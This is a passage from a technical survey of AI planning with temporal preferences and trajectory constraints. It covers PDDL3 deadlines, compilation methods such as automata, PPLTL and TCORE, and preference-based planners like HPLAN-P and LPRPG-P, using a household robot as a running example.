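In PDDL3, a missed deadline incurs its full penalty at once. Benton, Coles and Coles, in *Temporal Planning with Preferences and Time-Dependent Continuous Costs*, point out that this suits a passenger who arrives just after the ferry has left, but not a shop delivery that is one second late. Their planner, OPTIC, accepts costs that stay at zero until a soft deadline *d*, then rise linearly to their full amount *c* at a later time *e*. Between *d* and *e*, the cost at time *t* is *c*(*t* − *d*)/(*e* − *d*).

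If the penalty for giving medicine late rises linearly from 0 at minute 40 to a maximum of 10 at minute 70, giving it at minute 47 incurs a penalty of 2.33. PDDL3 can approximate this with ten `within` preferences, each with a penalty of 1, whose deadlines are three minutes apart starting at minute 40. The penalty is then 3 at both minute 47 and minute 49, so giving the medicine two minutes earlier doesn't improve the plan's score. More preferences would make the steps finer but the planning problem larger.

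OPTIC tracks time with a running clock. Each goal with a gradual cost has an extra action that "collects" the goal and adds the cost for that moment. These costs never fall as time passes, so a given plan has the lowest cost when every action happens as early as possible. A shortest-path calculation finds this schedule. OPTIC also computes a lower bound on the cost of the goals still to come, and discards partial plans that cannot improve enough on the best plan found so far.

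The minimum improvement that OPTIC searches for turned out to matter a great deal. With discrete penalties, the smallest possible improvement is the smallest penalty, but with continuous costs, endless partial plans may each promise a tiny improvement, and they can fill the computer's memory. OPTIC therefore searches in tiers. It first looks only for improvements of at least half the cost of its first plan, then a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth, and finally any improvement.

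Benton and colleagues compared continuous costs with series of three, five and ten discrete deadlines in three domains: lifts, astronauts' schedules and a production problem. Tiered search with continuous costs did consistently well. Without the tiers, continuous costs did worse than tiered search sometimes in the lift domain, often in the astronaut domain and most clearly in the production domain, where even three coarse deadlines led to better plans. The paper reports scores for each problem but no overall figure for the gain. The advantage seems to come from combining an exact cost with a search that starts coarse, since the exact cost alone was not reliably better.

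These costs depend on the time since the plan started, but the doctor's rule concerns the time since breakfast. Benton and colleagues left a gradual version of `always-within` for future work.

### Planners for PDDL3's clock times

For ordinary PDDL3 preferences, OPTIC chooses the time of each action by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable for each preference records whether the schedule violates it, and the program minimises the total penalty. On the 2006 competition's problems with durations and preferences, OPTIC found the best plan in most cases. But it solved only 9 of the 20 shopping problems, while SGPlan solved all 20. When the researchers added an unusable action to the files, SGPlan solved none of the shopping problems, which suggests that it depended on recognising the competition's domains.

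A planner can also use hard deadlines to rule out plans early. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* works backwards from each deadline. In its example, a crate must reach a depot by time 25. Unloading takes 2 units, so the truck must arrive by 23. The only route fast enough has two legs of 10 units each, so the truck must pass the halfway point by 13 and leave by 3. Loading takes 2 units, which leaves 1 unit to spare, so the planner can abandon any partial plan that wastes more than that.

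The 2024 method of Bonassi and colleagues rewrites all ten operators for numerical planners. It uses a counter τ that every action increases by 1. `(within t φ)` becomes `sometime (φ and τ ≤ t)`. For `(always-within t φ ψ)`, the method adds a variable *m* that stores the step at which φ became true without ψ, and is −1 when no deadline is pending. The planner may act only if *m* is −1 or τ − *m* is less than *t*, and the plan may end only if *m* is −1. With a limit of three steps between breakfast and medicine, plan E sets *m* to 4 when breakfast is served and resets it to −1 in state 7. If the robot did one more chore before giving the medicine, it would reach state 7 with the deadline still pending, and no further action would be possible.

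Their method did less well on deadlines, which they tested using `within` in the shopping domain, than it did overall. It solved 12 of the 40 problems, while OPTIC solved 14 and MIPS-XXL 25. They attributed this to the numerical planner they had used, because the same rewriting solved 27 with a different one. OPTIC's plans had on average 64 per cent fewer actions than those from their method with the original planner, and MIPS-XXL's had 73 per cent fewer.

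*Temporal Planning with Temporal Metric Trajectory Constraints* (Micheli and Scala, 2019) uses real time instead of a step count. Its example is an electroplating plant, where a hoist has to leave each item in one chemical bath for 10 to 12 minutes and in the next for 20 to 21. `always-within` can set the upper limits but not the lower ones, and `hold-during` needs times that are fixed in advance. Artificial actions can work around this, but a plant with two hoists, ten positions and twenty items would need 1,200 of them.

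Micheli and Scala instead let users write constraints on the times of actions. The doctor's rule would be "for every end of cooking at time *b*, there is a giving of medicine at time *m* with 0 ≤ *m* − *b* ≤ 30". This accepts plan E and rejects plan F. The planner must choose which later action fulfils each "there is", either during the search or after reaching the goal. On industrial problems, the best planners for ordinary PDDL with durations solved only very small cases, while this approach solved larger ones. It treats the time windows as hard constraints, so it rejects a plan that gives the medicine a minute late just as it rejects one that never gives it.

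Durations can also be compiled away. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+*, by Micheli, Scala and Valentini, translates actions with durations into PDDL+, a version of PDDL with processes that run as time passes. The translation takes polynomial time and lengthens plans by at most a constant factor. It doesn't cover constraints on the trajectory, so enforcing the doctor's rule in minutes would take a further translation like Bonassi and colleagues', adapted from steps to clock time.

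## Reducing a trajectory goal to a goal on the final state

An ordinary planner checks its goal only in the current state. To use such a planner for a trajectory goal, one has to add to each state the facts about the past that the goal depends on. The three wishes depend on very few. For W1, it is enough to record whether breakfast has been on the table and whether the medicine came too early; the robot's route doesn't matter. Adding such facts by hand, as in the first version of the robot's house, requires someone who understands both the wish and the domain. Planning researchers have found several ways to derive them from a formula.

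### Progression: carrying the formula along

TLPlan, Bacchus and Kabanza's planner, takes a planning problem and a temporal formula and returns a plan. It leaves the problem unchanged. For each state it reaches, it stores a formula that the rest of the trajectory must satisfy. It computes this formula by *progression*, which rewrites the previous formula using the state just reached. In the table, φ⁺ is the result of rewriting φ in that state.

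| Formula | What the rest of the trajectory must satisfy |
|---|---|
| a proposition `p` | `true` if *p* is true in the state, otherwise `false` |
| `X φ` | `φ` |
| `G φ` | `φ⁺ ∧ G φ` |
| `F φ` | `φ⁺ ∨ F φ` |
| `φ U ψ` | `ψ⁺ ∨ (φ⁺ ∧ (φ U ψ))` |

The planner rewrites each part of a "not", "and" or "or" formula separately. No state follows the last one, so the planner evaluates the formula there instead of rewriting it. At the last state in LTLf, `X φ` is false, `G φ` and `F φ` are equivalent to `φ`, and `φ U ψ` is equivalent to `ψ`.

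W3 is `G (stove → F ¬stove)`. As long as the stove is off, the implication becomes `true` and W3 stays as it was. In plan B this is the case until state 2, when the robot is in the kitchen. The next three steps look like this:

| Step of plan B | Stove | Formula for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| turn the stove on (state 3) | on | `W3 ∧ F ¬stove` |
| cook breakfast (state 4) | on | `W3 ∧ F ¬stove` |
| turn the stove off (state 5) | off | `W3` |

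In state 3, `¬stove` is false, so `F ¬stove` becomes `false ∨ F ¬stove`, which simplifies to `F ¬stove`. The planner adds this new obligation to W3. State 4 produces the same obligation, and the planner drops the duplicate. State 5 fulfils it. Plan C ends with the stove on, so the obligation is still open in the plan's last state, where it is false.

Progression can save a lot of search. In plan A, W1 becomes `false` in state 3, when the robot gives the medicine, so TLPlan discards this beginning and every plan that continues it. People also used formulas to tell the planner which courses of action were wasteful. Baier, Fritz and colleagues note in *Beyond Classical Planning* that TLPlan won the 2002 planning competition and that its formulas can cut the search space significantly.

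But progression doesn't guide the planner toward the goal. Suppose the family wants the kitchen window open at some point, `F window`. The formula stays `F window` until the robot opens the window, whether the robot heads for the kitchen or walks back and forth between the dock and the hall. It never becomes `false`, so the planner can't use it to rule out either path or to identify which one makes progress. Baier and colleagues give the example of a traveller with a budget of $2,500. A planner choosing a flight should avoid the most expensive ones, because the traveller still has to pay for a hotel. This requires an estimate of later costs, which progression alone doesn't provide.

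The stored formulas can also multiply. For the earlier condition that the stove was on exactly ten steps before the end, the formula has to record which of the last ten states had the stove on, because the plan might end at any time. This gives 1,024 possibilities. TLPlan must treat two visits to the same state of the house as different if their formulas differ. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, progressing an LTLf formula produces doubly exponentially many different formulas.

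### Putting an automaton into the planning problem

Most fast classical planners use *heuristic search*. They estimate how many actions separate each state from the goal and explore the most promising states first. A common estimate comes from a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false. These estimates require a goal that the planner can check in a single state.

*Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) therefore translates the formula into an automaton and builds the automaton into the planning problem. The result is a classical planning problem in which each automaton state is a proposition and the actions keep these propositions up to date. The automaton for W1 has the states "undecided", "kept" and "broken". Cooking breakfast changes "undecided" to "kept", and giving the medicine changes "undecided" to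 "broken". These are *conditional effects*, which occur only if a condition holds when the robot acts. The new goal also requires the automaton to end in an accepting state.

With `F window`, the automaton has one state for "not yet" and one for "done". The planner can now estimate the distance to "done" as it would for any other proposition. From the dock, the robot needs three actions (two moves and opening the window), and from the hall it needs two. Walking back to the dock raises the estimate.

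The automaton is nondeterministic, so several of its states may be possible at once, and the new propositions record all of them. This keeps the description short, so the condition about the stove ten steps before the end takes only 12 new propositions. The automaton can also have parameters. For a care home with forty residents, each of W1's three states can take a resident's name as an argument, which gives 120 facts instead of one very large automaton. Baier and McIlraith report that their method consistently outperformed TLPlan on standard benchmark domains, often by orders of magnitude.

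The main drawback is that the automaton can be exponentially large in the length of the formula. If the robot has to run twenty errands in any order, even a nondeterministic automaton needs a state for every subset of errands already done, so it has more than a million states. One could avoid this here by using a separate automaton for each errand, but not every formula splits so easily.

*Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals* (Torres and Baier, 2015) avoids the exponential growth by using *alternating* automata, whose number of states grows only linearly with the length of the formula. A run of such an automaton can split into several branches, all of which must succeed, and at some points there is a choice of how to continue. The 2015 translation follows a single run and leaves these choices to the planner, whereas the 2006 translation tracks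 every possible run at once. For `F window`, the planner chooses at each step whether to rely on the window being open now or to leave the requirement for a later step.

These choices and updates take extra actions between the robot's real ones, so the planner has to find a much longer plan. Torres and Baier proved their translation correct and found classes of formulas on which it seemed to do much better than earlier methods, though they also report weaknesses. In a later comparison on 416 problems, described below, their translation solved 19, while the exponential translation from 2006 solved 235, even though it can produce much larger problem descriptions.

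### Remembering the past with two propositions

A PPLTL formula has a truth value at every moment, whatever happens afterwards, so the planner doesn't have to guess about the future. De Giacomo and colleagues use this to compile PPLTL goals without building an automaton at all. Their method uses the step-by-step rule for "since" described earlier, from which similar rules for "once" and "historically" follow:

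- `O φ` is true now if φ is true now or `O φ` was true one step ago.
- `H φ` is true now if φ is true now and `H φ` was true one step ago (or there was no earlier step).

The planner therefore only has to remember the earlier values of a few subformulas. The method adds one proposition for each subformula that starts with "yesterday" and one for each "since", including the "since" inside "once" and "historically". Some of these coincide. W1 is `H (medicine → Y O breakfast)`, and it needs two:

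- `served-before`: breakfast had been served by the previous step.
- `broken-before`: the rule had already been broken by the previous step.

Both are false at the start. Every action then updates them at the same time, using the values from just before the action:

```
served-before  becomes  breakfast ∨ served-before
broken-before  becomes  broken-before ∨ (medicine ∧ ¬served-before)
```

The goal is `¬broken-before ∧ (medicine → served-before)`, plus whatever else the family wants at the end. The next table shows both propositions for two plans. Plan A gives the medicine in state 3 and serves breakfast in state 5. Plan B serves breakfast in state 4 and gives the medicine in state 6.

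| State | A: served-before | A: broken-before | B: served-before | B: broken-before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 and 7 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The new propositions are always one step behind, so the goal needs a second part to check the last state. If the robot cleans the kitchen, gives the medicine without serving breakfast first, and stops, `broken-before` is still false in the last state. The plan fails the second part of the goal because `medicine` is true and `served-before` is false.

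The updates are the same for every action, whatever it does to the house. The method adds no actions, so a plan for the compiled problem is also a plan of the same length for the original one. For the 20 errands in any order, it needs 20 propositions instead of a million automaton states. In the actual encoding, De Giacomo and colleagues use *derived predicates*, propositions whose values the planner works out from others by fixed rules. Planners that don't support derived predicates need a further translation, which adds some overhead.

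The method accepts only PPLTL formulas, and translating an LTLf formula into PPLTL may make it enormously longer. The method also doesn't forbid any action, so in plan A the robot may go on cooking and cleaning after it has broken W1. The planner's heuristic then has to detect that the goal can no longer be reached.

De Giacomo and colleagues tested their tool, Plan4Past, with the classical planner Fast Downward and a five-minute limit per problem. They first measured the overhead by putting "once" in front of ordinary competition goals. On 102 problems about stacking blocks and 150 about lifts, the planner's running time stayed close to its time on the original problems. They then used real temporal goals, which required stacking up to 20 blocks in a given sequence or serving up to 20 lift passengers in any order. As the goals grew, two automata-based compilers, FOND4LTLf and LTLFOND2FOND,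 ran out of time far earlier than Plan4Past.

These experiments show that the overhead is small, but they tell us less about how Plan4Past compares with other methods in general. No benchmarks with PPLTL goals existed, so the researchers wrote their own, using two kinds of goal that are short in both PPLTL and LTLf. Serving passengers in any order is about the worst case for a deterministic automaton. It also hardly needs memory, because no action in the lift domain makes a served passenger unserved, so an ordinary final-state goal would be enough. The compilers by Baier and McIlraith and by Torres and Baier were no longer available online, so the paper compares Plan4Past only with later tools, one of which builds on them.

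### Changing the actions by regression

*On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) describes a compiler called TCORE that handles hard constraints with the operators `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before` and `sometime-after`. Its basic tool is *regression*. The regression of a formula φ through an action *a*, R(φ, *a*), is the condition that must hold before *a* for φ to hold after it. It is φ with each proposition *p* replaced by the condition "*a* makes *p* true, or *p* is already true and *a* doesn't make it false". For example, R(medicine, give the medicine) is `true`, because the action always makes medicine true, and R(medicine, clean) is just `medicine`, because cleaning doesn't affect it.

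TCORE treats two groups of constraints differently. If a plan violates `always`, `at-most-once` or `sometime-before`, no later action can repair the damage. For these, TCORE uses regression to find out when an action would cause a violation and adds a precondition that forbids the action in that case. `sometime` and `sometime-after` require something to happen, so TCORE adds a proposition that records whether the plan has met the requirement so far, and makes this proposition part of the goal. For the robot, the result is short:

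| Wish | Action | Change |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | cook breakfast | new effect: `seen-breakfast` becomes true |
| W1 | give the medicine | new precondition: `seen-breakfast` |
| W2 | enter the nursery | new precondition: the baby is awake |
| W3 | turn the stove on | new effect: `w3-holds` becomes false |
| W3 | turn the stove off | new effect: `w3-holds` becomes true |

The goal also includes `w3-holds`, which is true at the start because the stove is off. The other actions don't change, because regression through them leaves the relevant formulas unchanged. In plan A the robot now can't give the medicine at step 3, so the planner never generates the state that breaks W1. If the man had already taken his medicine at the start, TCORE would report that the problem has no solution.

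To test TCORE, Bonassi and colleagues needed problems with hard constraints, but the 2006 competition used the operators they wanted only in preferences. They ran several planners on the competition's preference problems, chose up to five plans per problem that satisfied many preferences, and turned the preferences each plan satisfied into hard constraints. The resulting 416 problems are therefore all solvable. Each program had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem, and the planner LAMA solved the compiled problems. The table shows how many problems each method solved.

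| Domain | Problems | TCORE | 2006 automaton | 2015 polynomial | OPTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 94 | 92 | 35 | 0 | 33 |
| Shopping | 98 | 22 | 58 | 1 | 9 |
| Trucks | 79 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 67 |
| Order scheduling | 90 | 88 | 78 | 10 | 89 |
| Storage | 55 | 31 | 23 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 416 | 311 | 235 | 19 | 228 |

Two other planners that handle PDDL3 directly, MIPS-XXL and SGPlan, solved fewer problems (143 and 50). OPTIC was usually faster than TCORE on problems that both solved, because TCORE spends time compiling, but OPTIC ran out of time on many rover, shopping and truck problems that TCORE solved. The planners that handle PDDL3 directly did well when all constraints were prohibitions and poorly when the constraints required something to happen. TCORE produced 21 to 87 per cent fewer propositions than the 2006 translation, and ten to a thousand times fewer effects.

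The two automaton methods can handle nested formulas that TCORE doesn't accept, such as the rule that whenever a truck arrives at the depot, it must stay there until loaded. The test didn't measure this advantage. TCORE also did badly in the shopping domain, where it often failed before it finished compiling.

### Compiling without listing every action

The trouble in the shopping domain comes from *grounding*. A PDDL action usually has variables, as in "give the medicine to *x*", and grounding makes a separate copy of the action for each combination of objects. TCORE has to ground actions first because its regression works only on actions without variables. Mantenoglou and colleagues illustrate the problem with an action that picks up a tower of two blocks, which needs a copy for every ordered pair of blocks, or 9,900 copies for 100 blocks.

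Their compiler LiftedTCORE applies regression to the action with its variables still in place. Suppose W1 concerns only Anna, one of the forty residents. After the robot gives the medicine to *x*, Anna has had hers if *x* is Anna or she had it before. The compiler can therefore keep one general action, instead of grounding it into forty, and add the precondition that if *x* is Anna, her breakfast must have been served.

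A second compiler, LCC, adds the same preconditions and effects to every action instead of using regression. These check the constraints one step late, so the robot can give the medicine before breakfast, but no action is possible afterwards. An extra final action checks the last state. The delay can make a planner explore many more states. On the quantum-computing problems whose constraints had quantifiers, LAMA explored an average of 408,214 states after LCC and 224 after LiftedTCORE. In other domains the difference was much smaller, and LCC sometimes had the advantage.

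On the 280 problems from recent competition domains, LiftedTCORE and LCC produced far smaller compiled files than TCORE. Their files had 7 and 8 actions on average, while TCORE's had about 21,000 and in one case 411,000. On problems without quantifiers, compiling took 0.023 seconds with LiftedTCORE, 0.003 with LCC and 4.5 with TCORE. But LAMA solved almost the same number of problems after each. It grounds the problem itself anyway, so most of the advantage disappears once the search begins. Planners that can work without grounding would benefit more, but they currently have limited support for the conditional effects that these compilers produce.

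The lifted compilers did much worse than TCORE on problems with many constraints. Mantenoglou and colleagues also ran them on the rover, shopping and truck problems from 2021, some of which have hundreds of constraints. TCORE solved 194 of these, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39. A general action has to include the conditions for every constraint that any of its copies might affect, and LAMA often ran out of memory before it started searching. The 2006 automaton compiler, which also leaves variables in place, solved 137. It did best in the shopping domain, where it solved 58 problems and TCORE solved 24.

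### The same complexity class, but not the same cost

Planning for a final-state goal is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory. Planning for an LTLf or PPLTL goal is also PSPACE-complete if every action has only one possible outcome. It can't be easier than planning for a final-state goal, because a final-state goal is a special case of a trajectory goal.

It isn't harder, because a plan can be found using polynomial memory. Each state of the nondeterministic automaton stands for a set of subformulas, so with *m* subformulas there may be 2^*m* states, but each takes only *m* bits to store. A procedure can therefore guess a plan one action at a time and store only the current state of the house (*k* bits for *k* propositions), the current automaton state (*m* bits) and the number of steps so far. If a plan exists, there is one that never repeats a combination of house state and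 automaton state. That plan has fewer than 2^(*k*+*m*) steps, so *k* + *m* bits are enough for the counter. With nine propositions and five subformulas, the procedure stores 28 bits in total, although there are 16,384 combinations. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that a procedure that guesses in polynomial memory can be replaced by one that doesn't guess and still uses polynomial memory.

The argument depends on never writing out the whole automaton and on knowing what each action will do. If an action's outcome is uncertain, a guess about the rest of the trajectory may turn out wrong. A later section covers that case, which requires more computation for LTLf.

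No practical planner uses this procedure, because guessing and checking combinations one by one would take far too long. Real planners store the states they have visited and rely on heuristics, so their performance depends on factors that the complexity class doesn't reflect, such as the size of the compiled problem, the number of extra actions and how well the heuristic works with the new propositions. Some methods also exceed the polynomial memory bound. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a 2011 method by Sohrabi and colleagues that treats a past formula as a future formula on the reversed trajectory, builds the full automaton and then reverses it. In the worst case this takes exponential memory, although the problem can be solved in polynomial memory.

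A program with bad worst-case complexity can still be fast in practice. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, the best tools for turning LTLf formulas into deterministic automata first translate the formulas into first-order logic. The worst-case complexity of the next step, from first-order logic to the automaton, grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

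## Finding the most preferred plan

If W1 is hard, a planner can abandon plan A as soon as the robot gives the medicine, but if W1 is soft, the planner has to keep plan A because it may still be the best plan available. Coles and Coles (2011) observe in *LPRPG-P* that simple pruning is ineffective when the constraints can't all hold at once.

The planner must also decide which preferences to give up. Three preferences have eight subsets, and forty have about a trillion. The penalties determine which subsets are worth most, but checking whether a plan can achieve even one subset is already a planning problem. YochanPS, a planner from 2006, chose a subset during the search and then treated it as an ordinary goal. Baier and colleagues point out that this choice can take a lot of computation when there are many preferences.

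### HPLAN-P: find a plan, then a better one

The planner HPLAN-P extends TLPlan. It finds a plan that reaches the goal and then keeps looking for better ones, without ever choosing a subset of the preferences to satisfy.

HPLAN-P uses the 2006 translation to compile each trajectory preference into an automaton, and adds a fact that is true when the automaton accepts. In the robot example, we can call these facts `w1-kept`, `w2-kept` and `w3-kept`. For each preference on an action's precondition, HPLAN-P adds a counter of violations instead. The metric depends only on these facts and counters.

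**Estimating what is still possible.** From each state, the planner computes a series of *relaxed states*. It applies every available action at once, ignores whatever the actions make false, and repeats this with the result. The depth *d* at which a fact first appears is a rough measure of how hard it is to achieve. HPLAN-P can combine several estimates:

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
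| G, goal distance | the sum of *d*^*k* over the facts in the goal, for a chosen number *k* |
| P, preference distance | the same sum over the preference facts, leaving out those that never appear |
| O, optimistic metric | the plan's value if every wish that can still come true does |
| B, best relaxed metric | the best value the metric takes in any relaxed state |
| D, discounted metric | the metric with improvements counting for less the deeper they appear |

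O counts a wish as achievable if its automaton has a path to an accepting state (Baier, Hussell and colleagues, 2006, *Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences by Heuristic Search*). B is often more realistic. Suppose the family also wants the kitchen window open at some point, with a penalty of 4, but the window is stuck and no action opens it. The automaton still has a path to its accepting state, so O is 0 at the start. But "window open" never appears in a relaxed state, so B is 4.

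D weighs the value of satisfying a preference against the difficulty of doing so. If *M*ᵢ is the value of the metric in the relaxed state at depth *i*, then D = *M*₀ + Σ(*M*ᵢ₊₁ − *M*ᵢ)*r*^*i*, where *r* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose two unsatisfied preferences add 8 to the metric, one with a penalty of 3 that is first satisfied at depth 1 and one with a penalty of 5 that is first satisfied at depth 3. With *r* = 0.5, D subtracts all of the first penalty but only a quarter of the second, which gives 8 − 3 − 5 × 0.25 = 3.75.

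**Searching and pruning.** The planner finds its first plan using only the goal distance. For the robot, this could produce the plan that goes through the hall, gives the medicine and cleans the kitchen. That plan never serves breakfast, so it breaks W1 and has a value of 5. The planner then restarts and still compares states by goal distance first, but now uses estimates such as D and O to break ties. It also prunes every state whose bound, computed with O or B, is no better than the best value found so far.

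Once the best value is 5, the planner prunes any plan in which the robot gives the medicine before breakfast. Suppose it next finds plan B, with a value of 3. It then also prunes any plan in which the robot enters the nursery, because entering would bring the bound to 3. The remaining route goes through the hall and leads to the plan that satisfies all three wishes. That plan has a value of 0, and no state can have a bound below 0, so the search ends.

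### When the last plan is the best one

Baier and colleagues prove that the last plan HPLAN-P finds is optimal if the planner stops on its own and the bound for each state never exceeds the value of the best plan that continues from that state. O meets the condition on the bound if satisfying more preferences never makes the metric worse, which was true of every metric in the 2006 competition. Errors in the estimates that guide the search don't affect this result, because the estimates change only the order in which the planner examines states.

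The search must also stop, which Baier and colleagues guarantee if the worst possible value is finite and only finitely many plans have a value below any given bound. The penalties 5, 3 and 10 alone don't meet the second requirement, since the robot can add any number of trips between the dock and the hall without changing a plan's value. The requirement is met if each action also adds a fixed amount to the metric. Limiting plan length also makes the search stop, but it then finds only the best plan within that length.

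In the experiments, B was a more useful bound than O, even though the tested version of B, unlike O, can prune optimal plans. In the order-scheduling domain, the planner improved on its first plan in 18 of 20 problems when it pruned with B, but in only 2 when it pruned with O or did not prune. Combinations of estimates that used relaxed states did best in every domain except shopping, where O alone improved the first plan by 59 per cent on average, compared with 13 per cent for the weakest combinations.

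### PPLAN and LPRPG-P

PPLAN, the planner that Bienvenu and colleagues wrote for their language LPP, also uses an optimistic bound. It progresses the formulas after each action instead of compiling them, and it explores the partial plan with the best optimistic value first. Because this value is never worse than what the partial plan can achieve, the first complete plan that PPLAN selects is the best plan with at most *k* actions, where the user sets *k*.

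But the optimistic value, like progression in TLPlan, doesn't guide the search towards an "eventually" wish, because such a wish can't fail before the plan ends. In *On Domain-Independent Heuristics for Planning with Qualitative Preferences*, Baier and McIlraith (2007) therefore rewrote an LPP preference as a single ranked list of alternatives, compiled the temporal formulas and estimated the distance to each alternative. They reported a significant improvement over PPLAN in preliminary tests, but the ranked list can grow exponentially with the number of General Ands.

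HPLAN-P's relaxed states have a different weakness. Facts never become false in them, so a wish that holds at the start appears to hold forever. If the hall is blocked, for example, B is 0 at the dock even though every route to the kitchen breaks W2.

LPRPG-P handles such cases by recording, for each fact in the relaxed states, which preferences a plan has to violate to reach it. It keeps the cheapest set it finds. For the robot, the sets and their penalties are:

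| Fact | Hall open | Hall blocked |
|---|---|---|
| robot in the nursery | W2 (3) | W2 (3) |
| robot in the kitchen | none (0) | W2 (3) |
| medicine given, before breakfast appears | W1 (5) | W1 and W2 (8) |
| medicine given, after breakfast appears | none (0) | W2 (3) |

The planner can tell at the dock that a blocked hall will add a penalty of 3, and that waiting for breakfast avoids a penalty of 5. LPRPG-P also marks each preference as satisfied or unsatisfied, and as final if that can't change. It uses the relaxed states for this too, so the stuck window counts as a final violation from the start. The total penalty of all final violations in a state is a lower bound on the value of every plan that continues from it. LPRPG-P uses linear programming for preferences about quantities, such as keeping a battery above a certain charge.

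### Removing soft goals altogether

Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, showed that a planner needs no special method for soft goals if it can minimise total action cost. Their translation adds a closing phase to the plan, in which the planner must *collect* each soft goal that holds, at zero cost, and *forgo* each one that doesn't, at a cost equal to its penalty.

Their soft goals concern the final state, so the family's wishes first need facts such as `w1-kept`. For W1, the new actions are:

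```
end           needs: normal-mode
              effect: end-mode instead of normal-mode       cost 0

collect(w1)   needs: end-mode, w1-kept, not w1-settled
              effect: w1-settled                            cost 0

forgo(w1)     needs: end-mode, not w1-kept, not w1-settled
              effect: w1-settled                            cost 5
```

All the robot's ordinary actions now require `normal-mode`, so none can follow `end`. W2 and W3 get the same pairs of actions, with a cost of 3 for forgoing W2 and 10 for forgoing W3. The new hard goal is the old one plus `w1-settled`, `w2-settled` and `w3-settled`.

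| Plan | W1 | W2 | W3 | Added cost | Penalties avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forgo, 5 | collect | collect | 5 | 13 |
| B | collect | forgo, 3 | collect | 3 | 15 |
| C | collect | collect | forgo, 10 | 10 | 8 |
| D | forgo, 5 | forgo, 3 | collect | 8 | 10 |

The last two columns always add up to 18, the sum of the three penalties, so minimising the cost is the same as maximising the value of the wishes kept. This remains true when the robot's own actions have costs. At 1 per action, plan B costs 7 + 3 = 10 and plan C costs 6 + 10 = 16.

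The planner could settle three soft goals in six orders, all with the same result, so Keyder and Geffner fix one order to avoid needless search. An earlier test by other researchers had found that compilation did worse than handling soft goals directly. Keyder and Geffner attribute this partly to the lack of a fixed order and partly to an uninformative cost estimate that led the planner to forgo every soft goal.

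They tested the translation on problems from the 2008 planning competition, which had a track for final-state soft goals. Gamer, the winner of that track, had found provably optimal plans for 71 of 180 problems. HSP₀*, an ordinary cost-minimising planner, found them for 78 of the translated problems. In a separate test of planners that don't guarantee optimal plans, LAMA produced the best plan for 97 of 110 translated problems, while the best planner with built-in support for soft goals did so for 34. The translation did not help MIPS-XXL, which solved 55 problems with explicit soft goals and 50 after translation.

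*On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) extended the idea to the untimed trajectory operators. Its method analyses how each action can affect each preference and adds conditional effects only where they matter. TCORE, the compiler for hard constraints, would forbid an action that breaks W1 or W2. This method lets the robot take the action but makes `w1-violated` or `w2-violated` true, and the plan must then end with the corresponding `forgo`. The method tracks W3 much as TCORE does. Tracking a preference during the plan takes at most two facts, besides those for settling it at the end.

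### The 2006 competition and its benchmarks

The 2006 competition had four categories with PDDL3 features. *Simple preferences* covered soft goals on the final state, and *qualitative preferences* covered soft trajectory constraints without clock times. *Constraints* combined hard trajectory constraints with durations and quantities, and *complex preferences* did the same with soft ones. The organisers ranked planners in each domain by the number of problems solved and the quality of the plans, with running time as a secondary measure. They then added up the first and second places, which Gerevini's slides list as follows:

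| Category | SGPlan5 | MIPS-XXL | HPLAN-P | YochanPS | MIPS-BDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple preferences | 6 first | 4 second | – | 4 second | 1 second |
| Qualitative preferences | 5 first | – | 5 second | – | – |
| Constraints | 3 first | 3 second | – | – | – |
| Complex preferences | 5 first | 3 second | – | – | – |

(Percassi and Gerevini write that HPLAN-P won the qualitative category, which these results contradict.)

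SGPlan5 splits a problem into parts, solves them separately and combines the results. Baier and colleagues thought this approach explained its success, because SGPlan5 also did best in the categories without preferences. But Coles and Coles note that a later version, SGPlan 6, often relied on recognising textual features of the competition's domains to handle preferences. This reliance and SGPlan's failure on the slightly altered shopping problems make the 2006 ranking weak evidence of how well its method would work in a new domain such as the robot's house.

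Percassi and Gerevini ran seven cost-minimising planners on compiled versions of all 100 problems in the qualitative category, and LPRPG-P on the originals, with 30 minutes per problem. A planner's score on a problem is the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of its own plan, or 0 if it finds none. The table compares LPRPG-P with the best of the seven, a version of LAMA that checks during the search which soft goals are still reachable, on 20 problems per domain.

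| Domain | LAMA on compiled problems | LPRPG-P |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 16.98 | 11.36 |
| Shopping | 8.34 | 18.74 |
| Trucks | 15.43 | 7.10 |
| Order scheduling | 19.28 | 19.71 |
| Storage | 18.48 | 12.88 |
| Total | 78.51 | 69.78 |

Four other planners also beat LPRPG-P overall. The collect-and-forgo method did poorly on the shopping problems, which have many soft goals on the final state, with high penalties. It worked better for the `always`, `sometime-before` and `at-most-once` preferences. None of the problems has a `sometime-after` preference, so the test doesn't cover wishes like W3. The scores also measure only how close a planner's result came to the best known plan, which may be far from optimal.

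Finding provably optimal plans was much harder. For this test, Percassi and Gerevini kept only 1 to 40 per cent of the soft constraints in some versions of the problems. Even so, their planners solved at most 57 per cent of the storage problems, 25 per cent of the rover and truck problems, and none of the order scheduling problems.

These comparisons are old. The 2008 competition tested soft goals again, but only on the final state. Percassi and Gerevini still used the 2006 problems in 2019, which suggests that no competition had by then supplied newer problems with soft trajectory constraints. Mantenoglou and colleagues used newer domains in their 2025 tests, but all their constraints are hard.

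### Wishes for a task that never ends

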